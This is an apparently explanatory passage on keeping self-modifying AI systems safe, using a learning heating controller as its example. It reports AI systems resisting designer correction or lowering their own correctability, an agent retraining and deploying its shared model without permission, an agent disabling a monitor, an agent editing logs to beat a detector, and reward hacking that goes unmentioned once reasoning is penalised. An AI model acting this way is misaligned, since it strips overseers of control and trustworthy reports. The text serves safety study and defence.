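These theorems assume unlimited time and memory, which no real controller has. With a time limit, a checker can in principle decide whether a program obeys any given rule by running it until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs. The work also multiplies with the number of different inputs. If a sensor reports once an hour in half-degree steps from 15 to 30 degrees, there are 31 possible readings each hour and about 6 × 10³⁵ possible sequences of readings in a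 day.

The problem is also rarer than the theorems may suggest. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that it came from programs built to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. This is reassuring for edits that engineers write, but less so for a system that generates thousands of edits and keeps those that pass, because such a search can find edits that the checker wrongly passes, even if no one intends it to.

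### A fixed set of safeguards

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from carrying out forbidden requests.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that concerns the shortest program able to print a given text. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so some forbidden prompts can be printed only by programs longer than n bits. If a checker could verify that a particular prompt was one of these, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof for some prompt, then print that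 prompt. The search program needs only the number n and a fixed list of instructions, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. This contradicts what the checker verified, so no such checker can exist for large n.

The proof establishes less than the announcement suggests. The checker can't verify a fact about the length of a program, but a filter may still recognise the prompt as forbidden. A filter that blocks every prompt would also stop every attack, though it would make the system unusable. Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the proof does. Vassilev cites a 2025 study in which attacks on language-model agents almost always succeeded.

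The result concerns attacks through prompts, not systems that modify themselves, but the resulting advice applies to both. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails often, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. A company whose system updates itself has another reason to keep revising its safeguards, because the system changes even when the attacks stay the same.

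### Programs that come with a proof

A company can still accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must answer correctly for every program, but a checker that is allowed to reject some safe programs can be simple and never accept an unsafe one.

For example, the company could require the last instruction before every heater command to be:

if the sensor reads above 25, set h to 0

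The checker confirms that the instruction is there and that no other part of the program can reach the heater. This takes a moment and covers all 6 × 10³⁵ days at once. The rest of the program can still change, because any setting it calculates has to pass through this instruction.

The checker would reject a controller that sets the heater to (25 − T)/5, limited to between 0 and 1. This controller is equally safe, since the setting is 0 whenever T is above 25, but it lacks the required instruction. The company could add some rules of algebra to the checker, which would then accept this program but still reject other safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules n bits long leaves out some acceptable program of about the same length.

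This matters only if the company needs the rejected program. Pérez-Acle therefore suggests the more modest aim of a checkable set that contains every program the company must accept and none that it must refuse. The set may include or exclude programs that are safe but not required.

A proof of this kind is also much easier to find than the one a Gödel machine needs, which has to show that a change will be beneficial and so depends on the world. The system only has to prove that it still obeys a prohibition on its own outputs, and the company can test whether the change is useful. As with the certificates for parameters, the proof doesn't guarantee a comfortable room, and it assumes that the sensor reads correctly.

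### When a system can enlarge what it learns

A self-modifying system can also lose the ability to learn reliably, even if every change looks like an improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses polynomials to explain how this happens.

Suppose the controller predicts from the outdoor temperature whether a resident will turn up the heating in the morning. It calculates a polynomial in the temperature and predicts "yes" when the result is positive. If the polynomial's highest power is d, the prediction can switch between yes and no up to d times as the temperature rises, so a highest power of 1 allows at most one switch.

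The company has records of ten mornings with different temperatures, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of yes and no. The table shows how many of these patterns each family of polynomials can fit perfectly.

| Highest power | Patterns it can fit | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 3 | 260 | 25% |
| 5 | 764 | 75% |
| 9 | 1,024 | 100% |

If the residents had decided by tossing a coin, the simplest family would have a 2% chance of fitting all ten mornings. A perfect fit from that family is therefore good evidence of a real pattern. The last family fits any ten mornings perfectly, so its fit is no evidence that it can predict the eleventh.

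The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family can label in every possible way. For these polynomials it is d + 1. Suppose the system raises d by one whenever this improves its score. The larger family contains the smaller one, so raising d never worsens the fit to past data. If its score is that fit, the system has no reason to stop raising d.

Wang and colleagues prove where the limit lies. They consider the reachable family, which contains every model that the system could arrive at by following its own rule for accepting changes. Learning guarantees survive self-modification if and only if

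VC dimension of the reachable family ≤ K

for some finite number K. The guarantee in question says that, for any required accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the data look like. If the capacity has no limit, no number of examples is enough in every case.

The limit on capacity has to apply to the whole family of models the system can reach. A family that contains a single model has a VC dimension of 0, because it can label each case in only one way. But a system that can move freely among all such families can reach any labelling, and checking the capacity of each new version separately would not reveal this.

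The same theorem covers other changes once they are expressed as changes to the reachable family. Changing the training method within a fixed family does not change the capacity, but adding layers, tools or stored examples can raise it. Wang and colleagues compare the polynomial to a coding agent that keeps adding tools and templates until its programs pass a visible set of tests. Each addition seems justified, but together they may let the agent fit the tests without getting better at programming.

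### The two-part check

To stay within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose an update check with two conditions:

- the new version's error on validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ
- the new version belongs to a family, chosen in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a model's measured error and its true error, and τ is the improvement the company requires. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error must fall by at least 5 points. If it falls from 20% to 15%, the old version's true error is at least 18% and the new version's is at most 17%, so the true error has fallen by at least one point.

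Because ε applies to the whole family at once, the company can safely use the same validation data for many proposals, as long as it fixes the family, K and both margins before looking at those data. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the true error starts at 20% and the best model in the family has an error of 10%, the check can accept at most ten changes that each remove a point. (The check needs a lot of validation data, because ε shrinks slowly as the data grow.)

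The proof assumes independent examples from a source that never changes. The heating controller meets neither condition, because one cold hour tends to follow another, households insulate their homes, and the controller's actions affect its data. Wang and colleagues say that such cases need different statistical tools, although they expect limits on capacity to remain useful.

The capacity condition can also be too easy to satisfy. Any real device meets it, because finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For a controller with one megabyte of memory, the VC dimension of these programs is at most about 8 million, but a limit that high gives a useful guarantee only with an enormous amount of data. Large neural networks often predict well with far less data than the worst-case theory requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue only that a system that keeps enlarging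 itself can't rely on this happening.

More importantly, the check protects the system's ability to learn but doesn't ensure that it behaves well. A controller that heats empty homes can predict temperatures accurately, stay within its capacity limit and meet both conditions. A company also needs the specification, the prohibitions and the tests of behaviour.

### Would a system leave its check alone?

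All these checks work only if the system can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for improving its score may gain by relaxing the rule that limits it. Everitt and colleagues studied when an agent would have an incentive to make such changes. In their model, an agent chooses an action at each step and can also give itself a new goal or program. Whether it changes itself in this way depends on how it values the future.

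Suppose the controller's goal gives each hour a comfort score between 0 and 1, and each hour counts 0.9 times as much as the hour before. A constant score of s is worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10 × s, in total. The current program averages 0.8. The controller could replace its goal with one that gives every hour a score of 1. It would then leave the heater off, and the rooms would average 0.1 on the original goal.

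| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | The present program | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | The present program | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The rewritten program | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it predicts that the new one will be satisfied. The ignorant agent detects no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, and may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent predicts that the change would lead to cold rooms, so it rejects the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that every change such an agent makes to itself leaves its behaviour optimal for its original goal. It can still adopt harmless improvements, such as a faster calculation.

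This is only partly reassuring, because a realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the company discovers that the controller wastes fuel and prepares an update that averages 0.6 on the old comfort score. The controller assigns a value of 6 to the update and 8 to its present program, so it would avoid the update if it could. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will resist its designers' corrections. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

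The theorem also does not rule out an agent that would never change its goal but tampers with the information the goal depends on, for example by altering a temperature sensor. The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best action and knows what each rewrite will do, which is far from how language-model agents work.

### Small errors that grow

An agent that comes close to the best action at every step may still lose everything. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, take the same model and let the agent's choices fall short of the best value by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the loss can reach

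ε / γ^(t−1)

where γ is the factor that reduces the weight of each later step. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.74 at the 20th and 6.1 at the 40th. By the 45th it reaches 10, the most that the agent could ever have achieved.

The loss grows because the agent discounts future harm. Losing a full point 22 steps from now reduces the present value by only 0.098, which is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the agent might accept a rewrite that will cause this loss. An agent that cannot rewrite itself would reconsider when the time came, but the rewritten agent may no longer have the goal that would make it reconsider.

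Other imperfections do less damage in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its goal is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues prove that losses from slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong γ don't build up over time either.

These are worst cases. The model lets the agent make any change at any time and leaves out people who could correct it. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real systems will decline this fast. But their result means that a company can't rely on a nearly rational system to protect its own goals, and it strengthens the case for correction from outside.

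### Staying correctable

Correction from outside helps only if the system still responds to it. In their 2026 paper on systems that become harder to teach, Wang and colleagues argue that a self-modifying system is safe only if it behaves acceptably now and can still learn from people after any changes it is allowed to make.

Suppose the controller learns from its comfort score and from corrections the company sends, and it can change the weight of each. At first, a correction meant to lower the preferred temperature by one degree does so. If the system halves the weight of corrections every month, the same correction lowers the temperature by only 1/64 of a degree after six months. Nothing looks wrong in the meantime, because the controller still heats homes well and processes every correction it receives.

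The realistic agent would have a motive for this, since corrections threaten its present goal. But Wang and colleagues think correctability can also disappear without a motive. A system that simplifies itself might discard the distinction between empty and occupied homes because it rarely affects the score. No correction about empty homes could then work as intended.

Wang and colleagues agree that hard limits on a system's actions are often the best defence against immediate harm, but they argue that the system also needs to be able to learn, because a company will have to teach it new rules when circumstances change. They propose that an update check should reject changes that make the system less responsive to correction. They also suggest reserving part of the system's capacity for corrections, and accept that this may reduce its performance.

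### Agents that changed themselves unasked

An agent can change what its operators rely on without having a goal of its own. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a company that studies AI security, describes an experiment on this. The same language model powered both an application that translated requests into a made-up database language and the coding agent that maintained the application.

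The researchers asked the agent to fix wrong answers from the application, without mentioning training or replacing the model. The agent traced the fault to the model it shared with the application, trained that model further and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every later copy of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the model's parameters and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, although they couldn't always complete the update. Irregular had deliberately given the agent everything it needed, so the experiment shows what can happen under those conditions but doesn't measure how common they are.

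The updates had serious side effects. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, training by an agent removed a refusal the model had learned. Every service that used the shared model would have inherited both problems.

The agent had a sensible reason, since further training is a normal way to improve a model. But it treated permission to fix an application as permission to replace the model. The heating company could have the same problem if it asks an agent to stop complaints about cold rooms without saying whether the agent may change the learning rule.

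An equally vague request could weaken the company's oversight. Suppose the company asks an agent to stop false alarms from the software that monitors the controllers, and the agent switches the software off. If the company then asked whether the monitoring still works, the agent's answer might be false. The company would have to test the software directly, for example by sending it a reading that should set off an alarm.

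### Keeping the check out of reach

The most direct protection is to put the update check where the system can't edit it. Wang and colleagues suggest monitors that the system can't change, limits built into hardware, and approval from outside the system. Zhang and colleagues mention a part of the system that self-modification can't alter and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

The heating company could apply this by letting controllers propose changes to their code but not approve them. The company's server would run the check, and each device would install only versions with the server's digital signature. A separate mechanical switch in each heater could cut the power at a set temperature, whatever the software does. The same principle would have interrupted the update in Irregular's experiment, because an agent that could train a model but not deploy it would have had to hand the result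 to someone else.

The check will sometimes have to change, for example when the company revises its specification. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring any change to preserve the limits that the check enforces. But something then has to verify that the change does so, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. In practice, the chain of verification has to end with people or with a mechanism that the system can't reach.

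The evidence that the check uses needs the same protection. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers beat the detector by changing the logs it read, without changing the detector itself. If the controller writes the temperature records that the company uses to judge it, an edit to the recording code can make an overheated room look comfortable. A second thermometer that reports directly to the company would expose the difference between the recorded and actual temperatures.

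## Testing releases, limiting actions and undoing updates

An update check that the controller can't edit may still pass a bad version, because no test covers every house, season and resident. The heating company should plan for this, and can do so by releasing each new version to a few homes first and putting fixed limits on what any version may do.

### A staged release

For the heating controller, a release could go as follows:

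1. The company freezes a candidate, including its parameters, code, stored notes and learning rule, and records which data produced it.
2. Engineers test the candidate against the reference version on stored records and in simulation.
3. The candidate runs in shadow mode for two weeks. It receives live sensor readings and calculates heater settings, but the current version still controls the heater.
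4. The company installs the candidate in 40 of its 4,000 homes, picked at random from every type of home.
5. For a month, engineers compare those homes with similar homes that kept the current version, using stopping rules they wrote beforehand.
6. They widen the release to 400 homes and later to all of them, or withdraw it.

Freezing matters because a candidate that keeps learning during the tests is no longer the version that passed them. The same problem arises after release if each controller keeps fitting a and b to its own house. The company has then tested only the starting values, so it should also run the learning rule through several simulated years to see how a and b change.

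### Luck in the comparison

Stored records let engineers test a candidate on last January's coldest night in the middle of July. But a candidate may score better than the reference version by luck, and a company that tests a new one every week will have many chances to be fooled. Wei and colleagues give a rule that allows for this. Engineers score the candidate and the version it would replace on the same m independent cases, with a loss between 0 and 1 for each, and accept the candidate only if

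measured change in loss + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m) < 0

K is the number of candidates in each round, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the accepted chance of being misled at any point in the period. Suppose the company tests one candidate a week for a year with δ at 5%. If each of its 4,000 homes supplies one hour of data as a test case, the loss has to fall by more than 5.9 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 139,000 cases. Testing eight candidates a week instead of one raises the number of cases needed only to about 181,000.

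The cases must be new every week, because this rule, unlike the two-part check of Wang and colleagues, sets no limit on the capacity of the models. Wei and colleagues add that keeping the test cases secret doesn't make them safe to reuse, because each round's results still influence the next candidate. (The formula is pessimistic when two versions behave alike in most hours, and other statistical methods then need fewer cases.)

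When the company tests in simulation, it has to add a further margin of 2η to the left-hand side if the simulated loss can differ from the real loss by up to η for each version. If the simulated loss can be off by two points, for example, a candidate's measured improvement has to be four points larger.

### What a shadow run misses

A shadow run reveals faults that appear only with live data, such as a crash when a sensor drops out or a thermometer that reports in Fahrenheit. It can't show the consequences of the candidate's decisions, because the system doesn't carry out those decisions.

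Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and a house needs its heater at half power to stay at 20 degrees. A faulty candidate would keep the heater at 40% power. In shadow mode, the current version holds the room at 20, so each hour the candidate's choice looks only 0.2 degrees too cold. If the candidate controlled the heater, these shortfalls would add up, and the room would drop below 18 degrees after 14 hours and eventually settle at 16.

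Residents also cannot react to a setting that never took effect, so only a release to real homes can show whether they turn the heating up, complain or leave the scheme.

### Rare harms and slow drift

A small release is likely to reveal common faults but miss rare ones. The table gives the chance that a harm occurs at least once during a winter, for different numbers of homes.

| Homes harmed per winter | Among 40 homes | Among 400 homes | Among 4,000 homes |
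|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

These figures assume that the company watches all winter and notices every case. One month is only about a seventh of the time from October to April, and results from a mild October are a poor guide to January. Testing in 40 homes first is still worthwhile, because a fault that harms one home in 20 would harm about two homes instead of 200 across the fleet. For rare and serious harms, the company has to rely on limits that work even if no one has seen the harm before.

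Slow drift can pass through every stage because the company compares each candidate with a version that has itself drifted. To catch this, the company could leave 200 homes on the reference version all year. Suppose each weekly version lowers the share of hours that rooms stay within range by 0.1 percentage points. A month's comparison of 40 homes is unlikely to show that drop, but after 52 weeks the gap between the updated homes and the 200 others would be 5.2 points, which is much easier to detect. Those 200 households miss any improvements, so the company may need to rotate them or choose a newer reference version from time to time.

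The company also has to measure the right things at every stage, since even OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a small live comparison.

### A cut-off that works for any learner

Engineers can place a simple, fixed program between the learner and the heater. They usually call this runtime assurance if the program monitors the learner and takes over when necessary, and shielding if it blocks or replaces individual forbidden actions, though the terms overlap. F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

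For the heating controller, let m be the most that the heater can warm a room between one check and the next. The fixed program follows one rule:

if T > 26 − m, turn the heater off

Suppose the room starts at 26 degrees or below and only the heater warms it. If T is at most 26 − m, the heater can raise it to at most 26 by the next check. If T is above 26 − m, the heater is off, so the room cannot get warmer. Either way, the room is within the limit at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every check after that.

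The argument does not depend on how the learner works, so it holds for any parameters, code or learning rule, even if somebody designed the learner to overheat the room.

It does depend on m. A small flat may warm by 4 degrees an hour at full power, so with hourly checks the threshold has to be 22. With a threshold of 25, the flat could reach 29 degrees before the next check. Checking every minute allows a threshold of about 25.9 if the radiators cool down at once. Real radiators stay hot for a while after the heater stops, so m has to include that heat. The sensor must also read correctly, and the rule can't stop the sun from warming the room.

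Switching off isn't always safe either. If a broken sensor reads 40 degrees in January, the cut-off keeps the heater off and the pipes may freeze. The company could add a second sensor and a rule that runs the heater on low when the two disagree. An aircraft can't switch off in flight, so its backup system has to be able to fly it.

A cut-off can also corrupt the learner's data. Suppose the learner requests full power, the cut-off blocks it, and the room cools. If the log records only the request, the data will suggest that heating has little effect, and the learner will lower b. The log should record both the request and the actual setting. Comparing the two shows how often the cut-off intervened, which gives early warning of a bad version. If interventions rise from 2 to 20 per 1,000 hours after an update, the company has reason to withdraw the update even though no room has passed 26 degrees.

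### Why assistants are harder to limit

The cut-off is simple because a sensor can measure the harm as a single number. There is no such number for an assistant that writes text and uses tools. Advice to take two more tablets may be correct for one patient and fatal for another, and a fixed program can't tell which from the words alone. A second language model can judge the advice in context, but it also makes mistakes, so the company can estimate how often the check fails but can't prove that it always works.

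Fixed rules still work for the parts of an assistant's behaviour that a program can check. A company can cap spending, restrict which files an agent may delete, or list the addresses it may write to. These rules need to cover totals as well as single actions. A limit of £50 per payment would allow 100 payments of £49, or £4,900 altogether.

Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. An agent may have good reason to read a customer's file or to post to a public website, but doing one after the other can publish private data. Wei and colleagues suggest rules on where data may flow and on the order in which an agent may call its tools. They also recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, for a limited time, and insist that an agent should gain no new authority by creating a tool. They see no settled way yet to check the combined behaviour of changing tools or to decide when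 to revoke permissions. Where an agent controls a robot, they want emergency stops and limits on force and speed kept where the system cannot edit them.

### What rollback leaves behind

If a bad version gets through, the company can reinstall an earlier one, as long as it has kept a complete copy. Some homes will be offline when the company sends the instruction to reinstall, so it could also give each new version an expiry date. After that date, the device would return to the reference version unless the server had renewed the newer one.

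Rolling back an update can't undo what the system has already done. Wei and colleagues point out that it can't reverse an injury or wear on a machine, or give a patient back a missed chance of treatment. If an automated service has wrongly refused someone a benefit, that person's record stays wrong until somebody corrects it. A company therefore needs to record which version made each decision so that it can find the people affected.

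The bad version may also have left copies of what it learned. An agent's faulty procedure may remain in a shared library that other teams use, or in notes and stored results derived from it. Such notes can preserve an agent's changed behaviour after the company has restored everything else, as in Tallam's experiment. Wei and colleagues say that a company has to find every user of a faulty version, withdraw that version, restore the work that depended on it and investigate any unauthorised actions.

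It is difficult to prove that such a clean-up has worked. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful attempt is enough to establish an attack, whereas recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could become active again. Blocking the next harmful action doesn't prove that the clean-up worked, because the cause may still be in the system.

The data can bring the fault back even when no copies remain. Suppose a bad version heated rooms to 23 degrees for two weeks before the company withdrew it, and residents left the setting unchanged. The controller estimates what residents like by averaging the temperatures they left unchanged over the past four weeks. Two weeks at 20 degrees and two at 23 average 21.5, so the next update will heat the rooms too much again, even though the rollback restored every parameter exactly.

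The company can prevent this by marking each record with the version that produced it and leaving out records from the bad weeks. But some residents may have become used to 23 degrees, in which case they will behave differently than before. A good test of a rollback is to let the restored version learn for several rounds, in simulation or in a few homes, and check whether the fault returns.

### When training spoils the monitor

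A company can withdraw a bad version only if it notices the problem, and training can make problems harder to notice. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors search this text for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may stop mentioning the cheating but continue to cheat.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention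 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement despite these increases.

Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.4 and a shortcut earns 1, with a penalty of 0.8 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut openly then earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but taking it silently still earns 1. Training therefore shifts the model towards taking the shortcut silently, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

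Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run, though it comes from a single pair of runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

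Monitoring of this kind also depends on how well a model can control what it writes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, and that people didn't know it when the model came out because no test for it existed yet. When a new test appears, a company should therefore run it on its reference version as well as on the latest candidate.

If the heating company trained the controller to reduce the number of cut-offs, the controller might learn to hold rooms at 25.8 degrees, just under the threshold. Cut-offs would then be rare, and the company could no longer use their number as a warning of overheating.

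### Approving changes in advance in the United States

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide what their approval covers when a product keeps changing. In the United States, a maker generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, however, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

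FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI software should contain. It is guidance and does not bind anyone, and the FDA's website now lists a final version dated August 2025. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand
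- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

If the heating controller warmed an incubator for premature babies instead of a living room, it would be a medical device. The description might allow weekly changes to the controller's estimate of heat loss within a stated range. The plan would not cover changes outside that range. The protocol would say which incubators supply data, how the maker retrains the model, and which tests a new version must pass. The assessment would consider risks such as whether an update that suits most babies could overheat the smallest.

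The guidance covers changes that software installs automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning, and changes that people review and install. Under the guidance, makers should test the model on data that was not used in training, generally from different sites. The FDA may also require makers to tell it if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, the law requires the maker of the new device to compare it with the earlier device as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents small declines in later versions from lowering the standard for the next product.

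In 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It is an early example of authorised software with rules for later changes. The special requirements for this type of software include protocols for future changes, which state the measures, acceptance criteria and analysis methods that the maker will use to test those changes.

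Caption Guidance does not show that regulators accept a device that learns by itself. Around the time the FDA issued its 2024 guidance, it had not authorised any adaptive AI devices, according to FDA official Jessica Paulsen, as reported by Healthcare Dive. In a change plan, a maker can describe in advance how far a and b may move, but it would struggle to describe what a system that rewrites its own learning rule will do.

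### European law and aviation

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after release needs no new conformity assessment for changes that the maker determined at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. The maker carries out this assessment itself for many high-risk systems, whereas the FDA reviews a change plan before authorising the device.

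Under Article 15(4), makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A thermostat that learns from rooms it has overheated is a simple example. An ordinary home thermostat would probably not be high-risk, but one that served as a safety component of a gas boiler might be.

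As passed in 2024, the Act applies these provisions to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those covered by existing product-safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company has to check for amendments before relying on the original dates.

Aviation regulators are more cautious about learning in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that the maker trains and freezes before approval, but not models that keep learning in flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which change. An airline can still collect flight data and have the maker train a better model on the ground,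 but the new model needs approval as a fixed version.

ASTM F3269, an aviation industry standard, describes runtime assurance, which keeps a complex function within safe bounds by monitoring it and switching to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. The trusted function must be able to keep the aircraft safe by itself, so this method works only where engineers can say precisely what safe flight requires.

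## What restrictions cost in learning

European aviation guidance covers only models that stay fixed in flight, so an aircraft can't benefit from anything its model might have learned between approvals. Other restrictions on learning can have a similar cost, and a short argument shows why. Let S be the set of systems a company permits, and let L be a larger set that contains all of S. Then

lowest error in L ≤ lowest error in S

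because the best system in S is also in L. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this inequality to explain why they look for large certified regions. A restriction can never improve the best result available, but it may leave that result unchanged.

### When the loss is large, small or nil

Suppose the heating company allows the controller to set a, the rate of heat loss, only between 0.03 and 0.07. In most homes, such as an ordinary house where a is 0.05, the limit doesn't make predictions less accurate. In an insulated house, where a is 0.025, the controller has to use 0.03, which makes its prediction wrong by 0.1 degrees an hour when it is 20 degrees colder outside than inside. In the few homes that are exceptionally well insulated, where a is 0.01, the controller would predict a loss of 0.6 degrees an hour in the same weather, when the true loss is 0.2.

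The inequality also compares the best system in each set, but a company doesn't know which systems those are. The company picks the system that best fits its data, and a larger set offers more ways to fit noise.

Suppose the heater effect b has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 across all homes. A week of data from one home gives an estimate of b whose error has a variance of 1. The controller could use the home's own estimate, the average for all homes, or a restricted estimate that moves only a fifth of the way from the average towards the home's own estimate. The table gives the expected squared error of each, assuming that the house stays the same and the errors in different weeks are independent.

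| Data from the home | Own estimate | Average of all homes | A fifth of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 weeks | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The restriction removes four fifths of the error when there is one week of data, but makes the error 16 times as large when there are 100 weeks. A company should therefore loosen this kind of limit as it collects more data.

### The data a strict check needs

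An update check slows learning when it rejects changes that would have helped. The two-part check that Wang and colleagues propose accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the true improvement the company demands. Ignoring constants, the sampling margin is

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here K is the capacity limit, δ is the accepted chance that the margin ε is too small, and n is the number of validation examples. With a capacity of 50 and 95% confidence, ε is √(53/n). With 10,000 examples, ε is 7.3 percentage points, so a change must cut the measured error by about 14.6 points to pass. With a million examples, the required cut is about 1.5 points. Requiring a true improvement of one point adds one point to each required cut.

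If the error starts at 30%, the best permitted model has an error of 10% and each accepted change removes at least one point, the check can accept at most 20 changes. The sampling margin lowers this limit. The measured error starts at no more than 30 + ε, can't fall below 10 − ε, and must drop by at least 2ε + 1 points with each accepted change, so the check can accept at most two changes with 10,000 examples and eight with a million.

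Small improvements are the most likely to fail the test. With 10,000 examples, a change that cuts the true error from 30% to 25% would almost certainly fail. The company could test several such changes as a group, but a harmful change could then pass with the useful ones.

A tighter capacity limit makes it easier for useful updates to pass. If the two-parameter heating model predicts only whether a room will be too cold, its capacity is 2, and the required fall with 10,000 examples drops from 14.6 points to 4.5. But with a capacity of one million and a million examples, the margin would be 100 points, so no change could pass. A company that applied this worst-case formula to a large network would reject nearly every good update, so it would do better to test each candidate on fresh cases.

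### What privacy costs

The measured cost of differential privacy ranges from almost nothing to most of what a model would have learned.

In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023) adapted a speech recogniser trained on 100 hours of audiobooks to recordings by 34,753 volunteers, treating each volunteer as a separate device. Federated training without noise gave a word error rate of 19.1%. Adding noise for differential privacy raised it to 20.4% or 23.7%, depending on the amount of noise.

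A useful privacy guarantee would require far more people. Privacy loss is measured by ε, and a useful value is below 10. With 34,753 volunteers, the lower noise level gives an ε of about 120 million. Pelikan and colleagues calculate that the same noise would give an ε of 7.2 with about 70 million users, and that the higher noise level would give 4.5 with about 7 million. They assume that training would work equally well with that many users.

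Their model has about 250 million parameters, and a small company could not protect such a model with so little loss in learning. The heating controller is much easier to protect. In the earlier example with 1,000 homes, strong privacy added noise of only about 1%.

Better methods can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to clipping and noise. At the lower noise level, Pelikan and colleagues got a word error rate of 31.1% when they clipped each device's update as a whole, and 20.4% when they gave each layer its own limit. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar improvement on a small federated problem. Its model explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data without privacy protection, 96.66% with a fixed amount of noise, and 99.96% when the clipping and noise adapted during training.

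Weakening the privacy guarantee (raising ε) often brings little benefit. In one version of the federated method in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026), accuracy improved only slightly once ε passed about 2.5. *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) divided 1,600 X-rays among four clients. Raising ε from 1 to 16 improved precision, the share of positive diagnoses that were correct, by a relative 5.5%. At 16, precision was only 1% below its level without privacy protection.

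Language models can lose more, even with central training. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares two of Google's models after fine-tuning with and without privacy:

| Task | Model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | Gemma-2-2B | 92.6% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
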